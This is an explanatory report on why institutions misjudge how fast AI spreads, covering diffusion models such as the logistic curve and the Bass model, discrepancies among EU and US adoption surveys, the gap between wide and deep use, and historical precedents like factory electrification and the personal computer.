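# Why established institutions misjudge how fast AI spreads

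## What it means for an AI capability to spread

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of people, firms or countries over time. In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers published the standard account, *Diffusion of Innovations*, which sorted adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned that account into an equation. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many forecasting models based on that equation.

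Artificial intelligence has made this specialist topic a practical concern for governments, schools, professions and firms, which have to decide when to write rules, retrain staff or buy equipment. Each decision rests on an often unspoken estimate of how fast AI will come into use. These estimates have been wrong in both directions. Students and legislative staff were using chatbots before most schools and parliaments had rules for them, while driverless cars and automated reading of medical scans took longer than many experts had predicted. "Spread" can refer to several different events, so it helps to specify what was spreading before asking why the estimates were wrong.

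An AI system first has a capability, which means it can do something under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A company may then build a product that offers the capability to outsiders. Some people start to use the product, and the adoption rate is the share of a stated population that reports using it at all. Intensity of use is how much those people use it, which can range from once a month to all day. Finally, the economy (output, wages, hiring) or the likelihood of some harm may change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion.

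Any of these steps can take decades or never happen. Two of Rogers's cases, which Langrené and colleagues retell, show inventions stalling at different steps. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built an early personal computer, the Alto, but Xerox never saw its commercial potential, and the idea reached a mass market only through Apple's Macintosh. August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard did become a product, but hardly anyone switched to it, although according to Rogers it was better than the QWERTY layout.

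In Europe, AI has moved quickly through the early steps, but its progress through the later ones is less clear. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of EU citizens use AI tools in their personal lives and more than a third use them at work. Among firms, the adoption rate was 20.0% in 2025. The European Data Portal, the EU's official data site, adds that roughly 40% of people aged 16 to 24 use generative AI for learning. These adoption rates cover different populations and purposes, and none of them measures intensity of use, so an accountant who tried a chatbot once for work counts the same as one who uses it all day.

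Evidence on the last step is thinner. In Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 81% reported that AI had sped up decisions and execution, but only 25% said they were deeply transforming the business. Deloitte sells advice on such transformations and the leaders were assessing their own firms, so neither number is strong evidence on its own. Still, the gap between them is roughly what one would expect if reorganisation lags well behind use.

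### More users, or more actors who can obtain it

Researchers who work on AI risk often use "diffusion" to mean growth in the number of actors able to obtain a given capability, whether or not they use it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how this happens in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance, so the cost of training a model to any given level of performance keeps falling.

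Their figures for image recognition are fairly consistent with each other. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, halved every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a $1,000 training run by a factor of about 160 over four years, to around $6. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

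Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of falling prices. The access effect lets more actors reach a fixed level of performance. The performance effect gives every actor more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead and tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Small actors can therefore catch up with last year's frontier without getting closer to this year's. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) estimates that 29 organisations had by 2024 trained models with more computation than GPT-3.

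A capability can also spread when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Other actors then get the capability without paying to train it, and the developer cannot take it back. The framework is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that money for computing does not guarantee a strong model, since training one also takes skilled engineers. But it explains why one kind of spread can happen without the other. A chatbot that runs on one company's servers can gain hundreds of millions of users while that company alone controls the capability and can restrict it at any time. If a dozen groups download an open-weight model, the change will not show up in adoption surveys, but a dozen more actors will have the capability. The number of users usually matters most to a school or a labour ministry, but the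 dozen groups may matter more to someone worried about misuse in biology or hacking, because very few users can change the risk.

### What counts as a misjudgement

A misjudgement here is a gap between what an institution expected and what happened. Checking a claim such as "they underestimated AI" requires knowing the misjudgement's object, direction and horizon. The object is the stage that the expectation was about, in a stated population. The direction is too slow if the institution expected less spread than occurred, and too fast if it expected more. The horizon is the date by which the institution expected the spread to happen; a forecast can be far too fast for 2020 and about right for 2030. Institutions that publish no forecasts can still misjudge. A school that keeps setting the same take-home essays is acting as if few pupils will use AI to write them, although it may know better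 and lack an alternative.

Under this definition, an institution can overestimate the speed of one stage while underestimating another. For example, a hospital might plan for software to replace its radiologists within five years without knowing that half its doctors already draft letters with a chatbot. It would be expecting the last stage too soon while underestimating how far adoption has already gone.

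The European Commission, the EU's executive, underestimated how fast firms would adopt AI. The EU wants 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or data analytics by 2030. The share using AI had risen only from 7.6% in 2021 to 8.0% in 2023, and an annex to the Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024) projected that it would reach 16.8% in 2030. It passed that level in 2025, five years early.

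The same annex projected that the number of employed information technology specialists would rise from 9.8 million in 2023 to 12.2 million in 2030. These specialists are part of the complementary investment in AI, meaning the reorganisation, training, equipment and rules that a technology needs before it becomes productive. By June 2026 the European Commission described progress towards its target for specialists as stagnant and the shortage as severe. The projection runs to 2030, so any verdict is provisional, but on present evidence the Commission underestimated adoption and overestimated complementary investment.

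The annex called its projections a "conservative lower bound" that assumed no new policy. The European Commission (2024) left out that qualification when it announced the findings to the public, saying that current trends would lead to "only 17% AI by 2030".

### The S-curve and its unknown ceiling

The 16.8% came out of a formula that most forecasts of adoption share in some version. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to reach. The logistic curve describes that S-shape:

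a(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the adoption rate at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The speed r determines how fast the number of people who have adopted grows relative to the number who eventually will but have not yet. The ratio of the first group to the second multiplies by exp(r) each year, where exp is the exponential function. If r = 0.6, the ratio multiplies by about 1.8 each year.

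The Bass model adds a reason why people adopt:

da/dt = (p + q·a)(1 − a)

In this equation, a is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the ceiling, and da/dt is the rate at which it grows. The factor (1 − a) is the share who have not yet adopted. These people may adopt independently, after reading a news story or seeing an advertisement, and p, the coefficient of innovation, measures how readily they do. They may also copy existing adopters, whose influence grows as a rises, and q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strong that influence is for a given a. If p is zero, only imitation remains and the equation gives a logistic curve with r equal to q.

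New adoption peaks at time (ln q − ln p)/(p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.01 a year, the peak comes 7.7 years after launch. If p is 0.05 instead, it comes at 4.2 years, so a modest number of people who need no persuading can bring adoption forward by years. Both models describe whether people adopt a technology, not how much they use it afterwards. For earlier technologies, intensity of use did not follow a logistic curve.

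The ceiling, K, is the difficult parameter for a forecaster. Suppose two technologies both start at 5% adoption. One has a ceiling of 50% and a speed of 0.6, and the other has a ceiling of 95% and a speed of 0.55.

| Years after start | Ceiling 50%, r = 0.6 | Ceiling 95%, r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 31.7% |
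| 6 | 40.1% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 88.5% |

After two years, both technologies stand near 14% adoption, about a tenth of a percentage point apart. A survey would need more than 300,000 respondents to get its margin of error down to that gap, and a survey of 1,000 people could not reliably separate the two until around the fourth year. Yet half the population eventually adopts one technology, while nearly everyone adopts the other. The early curves look alike because growth, relative to the current level, equals r(1 − a/K), where a is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the speed. When a is small, the ceiling barely affects growth, so a slightly higher speed is enough to hide a lower ceiling. At the start, the two curves grow at rates of 0.54 and 0.52 a year.

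Extending the recent trend in a straight line does not avoid the problem. A line through the first two values in the 50% column is too low after six years, at about 26% when the true figure is 40%, and too high after fifteen, at 56%, which is above the ceiling.

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that no unbiased method can estimate the eventual number of adopters, N, until the forecaster has observed a number of adoptions that grows as N to the power two-thirds. When imitation drives adoption, reaching that number takes about two-thirds of the time until new adoption peaks, although the coefficient of imitation is much easier to estimate. Even that wait is a best case, because the proof assumes that the Bass model is true and that the forecaster records every adoption as it happens, which no survey of AI use comes close to doing.

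The data behaved much as the theorem predicts. When Baek and colleagues fitted the Bass model to Amazon product reviews, a stand-in for sales, the errors tracked the theoretical limit. They also fitted a related model to seasonal flu. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts still missed its height by more than 50%. When the researchers gave the model the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of the forecasts were off by less than 50%.

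So an early forecaster has to get the ceiling from somewhere other than the data. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists the usual options: managers' opinions, parameters from similar products, or Bayesian methods, which start from a stated prior belief and update it as sales data come in. The Commission's forecasters used the second option to set the speed of adoption. *Methodology to project Digital Decade trajectories towards 2030* (Torrecillas, Papazoglou et al., 2023) explains that they had a single observation for AI, so they borrowed the speed at which firms had taken up big data. They set the ceiling at 80% to leave some room above the 75% target. The 2024 annex kept both choices.

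The 16.8% figure implies that the borrowed speed was about 0.12 a year. AI's own two data points at the time implied a slower speed, about 0.03, which would have put the 2030 figure below 10%. Between 2023 and 2025 the speed was about 0.55. No logistic curve with a constant speed and that ceiling fits both periods. A likely explanation is that the indicator combines text mining, speech recognition, industrial robots and text generation, so a new adoption curve began within the existing data series when chatbots reached the public in late 2022. The ceiling may also move. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technologies whose ceilings rise as related technologies develop. If AI's ceiling rises in this way, even a perfect estimate of K would go out of date.

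Two more years of data determine the estimate of recent speed for any assumed ceiling, K, but leave the ceiling itself as uncertain as before. The logistic curve through the 2023 and 2025 figures reaches 67% of firms by 2030 if K is 80%, and 39% if K is 40%. Both curves pass within a percentage point of the 2024 figure of 13.5%, which The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports from the official data.

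## How AI use is counted, and why official figures disagree

Three surveys put AI use in the American economy at 18%, 41% and 78% at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compared these figures and rated the surveys as high quality. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) had already found similar disagreement, with surveys of firms ranging from 5% to about 40% and surveys of workers from 20% to 40%. An institution that treats any one of these numbers as the adoption rate can misjudge the spread of AI even before it makes a forecast.

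The 18% is a share of firms and comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 replied each round in late 2025.

The 41% is the share of employed adults who answered yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey with 5,000 to 6,000 respondents. Generative AI here means software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, such as ChatGPT.

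The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives. In November 2025, 1,032 of them answered questions about seven technologies, which included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. The figure is the share of the labour force working at firms that use AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves. It falls to 54% when only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are counted.

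The Census figure has since risen to 25.0% of firms for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. The worker figure reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The Atlanta Fed had asked executives its AI questions only once when Allen wrote in April 2026.

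### Counting firms and counting employees

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Only 0.9% have at least 250, but those firms employ 56.2% of workers and use AI more than small firms do. An AI-use rate calculated across firms therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while one calculated across employees mostly reflects large ones.

The share of firms that use AI is calculated by multiplying each size class's adoption rate by its share of all firms and adding the results. Using each class's share of employment instead gives the share of employees who work at an adopting firm. The table shows both, using Allen's figures for the size classes. For spring 2026, the rates for the two larger classes come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, and the 19% and 27% are assumptions. The October rates are six-survey averages calculated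 by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, except for the 23%, which stands in for four narrower classes with rates from 21.1% to 23.8%.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | AI use, spring 2026 | AI use, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 19% | 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 33.5% |
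| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 40.7% |
| Average by firms | | | 20% | 23% |
| Average by employees | | | 31% | 34% |

The same answers from the same firms give 20% or 31%, depending on whether one averages by firm or by employee. In the spring column, firms with 250 or more employees contribute 0.3 percentage points to the average by firm and 21 points to the average by employee. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in real data. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment.

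Most of the gap between the two surveys of firms must come from what the surveyors asked, who answered, and which firms agreed to take part. Allen considers differences in samples and units of analysis the most likely main reason why the surveys disagree, but employment weighting and firm size explain only part of this gap. Weighting by employment lifts the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which is 14 points of the 60-point gap. The executive survey found AI at 69.4% of its firms even before weighting. Its sample leans towards larger firms, but a sample with that mix of sizes and the Census adoption rates from the spring column would give only about 28%.

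An employment-weighted share of firms should normally exceed the share of workers who use AI, because it counts every employee of an adopting firm, including those who never use it. The worker survey puts the share of workers at 41%, which is below the executive survey's 54% for language models but above the Census survey's 32%. The worker survey covers government employees and the Census survey does not, which may explain a little of the gap between those two. But some people who use AI for their jobs must work for firms that do not report using it.

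Bonney and colleagues looked for such cases by asking separately about AI use in the firm's business functions and in its workers' tasks. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and either kind of use could occur without the other. Weighting by employment raises the 23% to 41%. The match with the worker survey's 41% is a coincidence, because the Census figure again counts everyone at a firm where some workers use AI.

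### What the question covers

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose the phrase to capture substantial uses and leave out simple tasks like drafting emails, but many respondents took the phrase to exclude them altogether. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's account of its interviews, in which some owners thought the question did not apply because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no and then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

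In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once. Actual use could not have grown that much in a few weeks, so nearly all of the increase came from the wording. Allen's breakdown by industry supports this. Reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing, where few people would describe marketing or bookkeeping as producing goods, but by only 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where writing and analysis are the product.

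The old wording also distorted the comparison with Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Its survey, the source of the European Commission's adoption rates, leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only 21% of the European firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising business processes.

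According to official figures, about 7% of American firms used AI in early 2025, compared with 13.5% of EU firms in 2024. Surveys of workers, however, showed more use in America. When economists at the St. Louis Fed compared only the use of AI in production, the European average was about 4%, lower than the American rate. Only Austria and Sweden were above it.

Those economists then tried to estimate how American firms would have answered the European question. Across European countries, the rate of AI use for any purpose averages five times the rate for production, and that relationship implied an American rate of 34%. The new Census wording produced 17%. Applied to the old measure's October 2025 rate of 10%, the same method would have overshot by even more, predicting 45.4%.

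The St. Louis Fed attributes the shortfall mainly to asking one general question instead of listing eight technologies. A list may remind respondents of software they would not otherwise call AI, and special Census supplements with longer lists found higher rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, made little difference to the American figure. The European ratio may also not hold in America, so the 34% is weak evidence about the true level. There is much stronger evidence that the old question missed a great deal of use, because it comes from a change of wording within a single survey.

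In several early papers, researchers took the low American numbers as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through firms, then tried to explain why workers had adopted it so much faster than their employers. Investors used the series too. In September 2025 the asset manager Apollo published a chart that seemed to show use at the largest firms declining from about 14% to 12%. That two-point dip in a narrow measure was a poor reason to expect a slowdown. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for those firms was about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The rise from 12% to 30% reflects both a change in the survey question's wording and real growth, but the two later figures are based on the same question and can be compared directly.

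Changing a survey question breaks the data series. A Census economist told Ramp that the bureau should have kept the old wording because it would otherwise be unable to track growth from 2023 to 2025.

The series changed again less than a year later. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". The question includes new examples and a note that this used to be called AI.

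The measured rate barely moved, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old name to 24.2% and then 25.0%. But 13.9% of firms now say they do not know, compared with 10% to 11% in late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, and the change of examples makes the cause harder to identify.

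### Who answers, and what they would like to report

The person who fills in a Census form may not know whether colleagues in another department use AI. Allen thinks this is less of a problem because most people in that position answer "do not know" instead of guessing. Even if every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI, the rate would have been about 29%, far below the executives' 69.4%. The true rate could be higher if some respondents wrongly answered no, but the surveys cannot show how many did.

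Executives have a wider view of the firm, but they may also feel pressure to report progress. Allen suggests that managers and employees had reason to play down their use when chatbots were new and companies worried about leaks of confidential data, but that senior leaders have more recently had reason to present AI as a sign of efficiency. If so, part of the measured growth since 2023 comes from a greater willingness to report use, though Allen has no estimate of how much. Unsanctioned use, meaning use without the institution's knowledge or approval, would make the worker and firm figures differ, but Allen doubts that it is still a major cause.

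Ramp, which handles corporate spending, measures AI adoption from payment records, which do not depend on anyone's memory or candour. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Its adoption rate was 46.6% in December 2025 and 55.9% in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make it too low. Yet it is more than double the Census rate for the same month. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and a single subscription is enough for a business to count as an adopter.

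Surveys aimed at large organisations find even higher rates of AI use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares these lower figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The survey may describe big companies fairly, but it is of little use for judging what a typical firm does.

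### Wide use and deep use

All of the figures so far are adoption rates, which measure how widely AI is used. The worker survey is unusual in tracking both adoption and intensity, or how much people use AI, over time. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* is the source of the figures for hours.

| Generative AI at work | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
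| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

By mid-2026 nearly half of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted only about one work hour in sixteen. The time saved, averaged over all workers, was 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is the least reliable of the three figures because workers estimate their own savings, and few can know how long a task would have taken without AI.

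If users work about the same hours as everyone else, dividing assisted hours by the share of users shows that AI assisted roughly 12% of a typical user's hours in 2024 and 14% in 2026. On that basis, about 70% of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and the rest from existing users using AI more. The adoption rate fell two points to 31.0% in the last quarter of 2024, then rose in each of the next six quarters. The fall is close to what sampling error could produce in a survey of this size.

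How often someone must use AI to count as a user matters as much as who is in the sample. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a survey of households, separate from the bureau's survey of firms. In March 2026, 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. At the time, the bureau was reporting that about 19% of firms used AI.

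Of those 55%, 30% had not used it in the past week, and only 24% had used it every day. So about 39% of all workers were weekly users and 13% were daily users. The Real-Time Population Survey differs by about ten points on whether people use AI at all, but its figures for weekly use (39.2% in the second quarter of 2026) and daily use (12% in November 2025) are almost the same. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a similar drop in a Gallup poll from February 2026, in which half of employees had used AI at some point in the year but only 28% used it daily or several times a week.

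Firms and occupations show the same pattern of wide, shallow use. In the study by Bonney and colleagues, 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. At least half of workers use AI on under 3% of individual job tasks. *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) finds that even executives, who report the highest adoption rates, used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

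### Which figure fits which decision

A ministry that wants to help small businesses adopt AI needs the Census survey's share of firms using it, broken down by size. About a quarter of American firms report using AI. The 78% figure reported by executives mostly describes large employers, so an official who relied on it would wrongly conclude that small businesses needed little more help.

For setting rules on confidential data or training staff, the number of people who use AI tools matters more, so the worker survey is the better guide. Someone who planned from the Census figure in late 2025 would have expected 18% of workers to use AI, or 10% with the older wording, when the worker survey showed 41%. An institution that makes this mistake prepares too late and for too few people.

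The executive survey suits questions about employers, such as how many workers might be covered by a duty on firms that use AI. Allen treats its 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The figure would have been nearly double the actual rate of use if it had been read as one.

Forecasts of productivity or employment should use the share of work hours that AI assists. An economist who used the 45.2% of workers instead would overestimate that share by a factor of seven and expect large economic effects too soon. Even the correct share isn't enough for a forecast, since firms can use the time saved to produce more, to cut staff or for nothing in particular. In the Census supplement of early 2026, reductions in employment were rare, at 2%.

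Estimating speed requires figures based on the same survey question throughout. Under the "any of its business functions" wording, and before the change of name, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, that is a speed of about 0.54 a year. A forecaster who overlooked the change of wording and started from the 10% of October 2025 would get about 1.1, twice as fast. Extending the curves to October 2028 gives 45% of firms with the consistent figures and 65% with the spliced ones.

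## How fast earlier technologies spread

A few years of data cannot show where an adoption curve will level off, so forecasters often turn to earlier technologies. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases they consider comparable, and use it to find a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in those cases. For new technologies, the base rate is usually an adoption lag, the time between a stated starting point, such as invention, and a stated level of use. Published lags range from two years to more than a century. Much of that range comes from real differences between technologies, but a good deal comes from what researchers counted and which starting point they chose.

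### From invention to first use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) later extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks, solar power and electric cars. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), put the average at 41 years across 139 countries.

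Both figures measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country after its invention anywhere in the world, not how long it takes half the population to start using it. They are averages across rich and poor countries. For electricity, the average is 49 years. The American lag is close to zero, because Edison began selling electric power in the United States in 1882. Yet electric service did not reach roughly two in five American homes until about 1922, according to figures in Esposito and Zhang (2026), *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

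Records of first use are patchy, so the economists infer the date of arrival from the shape of the later curve:

y = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − T − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses, t is the year, T is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably received it recently. The height of the curve, b1, reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The method sometimes gives odd estimates, including negative lags. Fink and colleagues discarded estimates that were imprecise or that put adoption more than ten years before invention, leaving 57% of their country–technology pairs.

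| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies arrive sooner, with the lag shrinking by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or two-thirds over a century. But the year of invention accounts for just under half of the variation in the lag worldwide and only a fifth among advanced economies. For example, the researchers date electric cars, computers and mobile phones to 1973, yet electric cars took 23 years longer to arrive than the other two. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?* attributes the difference to charging networks, grid capacity and late policy incentives.

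The evidence that the trend has steepened since 1990 is weaker. It comes from three generations of mobile network, and operators could build each on the sites and customers of the one before. The 4G figures also include everyone covered by a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Because the data end in 2023, they cannot include 4G lags longer than 14 years, so the average excludes the slowest adopters.

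Early arrival does not guarantee heavy use. The internet reached the countries in the sample after six years on average, but they used it less than half as intensively as advanced economies did. Generative AI is too new to be included in WIPO's estimates, although people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release. Its lag to first use is therefore about zero, but a ministry cannot use that figure to predict how many of its staff will use AI in five years.

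Household goods are a closer precedent for spread within a country. WIPO cites a study by the marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved.

### Electric motors in factories

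A refrigerator works as soon as someone plugs it in, but manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors. The economic historian Paul David made this the standard example of a slow payoff. His *Computer and Dynamo* used it to explain why rapid innovation in computing had brought disappointing productivity gains. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives the fullest account of the engineering, based on engineers' reports of the time.

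In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines had work, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. During the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so that a department without work could switch its motor off. This typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was a poor reason to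 scrap equipment that still worked.

The large gains came with unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes and better lighting, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

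Unit drive still spread slowly. It needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and many small factories had to wait for a utility to sell them power. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used it. Devine infers from textbooks and trade debates that it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for some purposes in 1926.

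| Year | Motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors passed half of factory power capacity around 1919, about 36 years after they were first used in a factory. Output per hour had risen by only 28% over the previous two decades, but it rose by 72% over the next one.

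David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in electrifying factories largely to the existing plants. Replacing a plant built for steam was not profitable while it was still serviceable. The real price of electricity from utilities fell sharply from about 1914, and in the investment boom of the 1920s firms built plants designed around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a common cause.

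Other changes besides electricity may have contributed to the surge in American productivity. World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70% relative to prices in a decade. Firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, so motors very likely mattered. But because so much changed at once, the American case is only a rough guide to how long rebuilding takes, and it cannot show how much of the surge came from rebuilding alone.

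### Why measured productivity dips first

Accounting may explain part of such a delay. Electricity is the classic general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics mismeasure productivity whenever such a technology arrives. Firms have to redesign processes, train workers, build managers' experience and adapt software. This complementary investment is often larger than spending on equipment, but most of it never appears on a balance sheet.

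Statisticians calculate total factor productivity growth as what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

gA = gY − sK·gK − sL·gL

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm then moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. It now makes 90 units with the same workforce, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something of value. Once they finish, all 100 return to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% from 90 units to 115, and the whole rise counts as greater efficiency in the statistics, although part of it is a return on the redesign. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

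The model does not specify when the rebound will come. Measured growth is too low while firms are putting heavy effort into new hidden assets, and too high once the finished assets contribute more than the new ones absorb. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from stock prices. When a firm's market value exceeds the cost of its recorded assets, they count part of the difference as unrecorded investment. With that adjustment, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap would have shrunk if the rebound had been outweighing the dip, but it was still growing 40 years after the first popular personal computers. The effect of AI was small in 2017, but increasing.

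These estimates depend heavily on investors valuing firms correctly, and the model assumes that firms have no power over prices. A stock-market bubble or monopoly profits would look like hidden investment. The J-curve is also hard to use as a forecast, because a technology that will never pay off also absorbs effort and yields little at first. Weak productivity growth may therefore be followed by a surge or not.

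### Generative AI beside the computer and the internet

Surveys allow a more direct comparison of adoption. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) modelled their questions on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They dated each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

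Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 26.5% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work three years after the IBM PC's release. In both cases, about 40% of graduates had adopted the technology, compared with about 20% of other workers.

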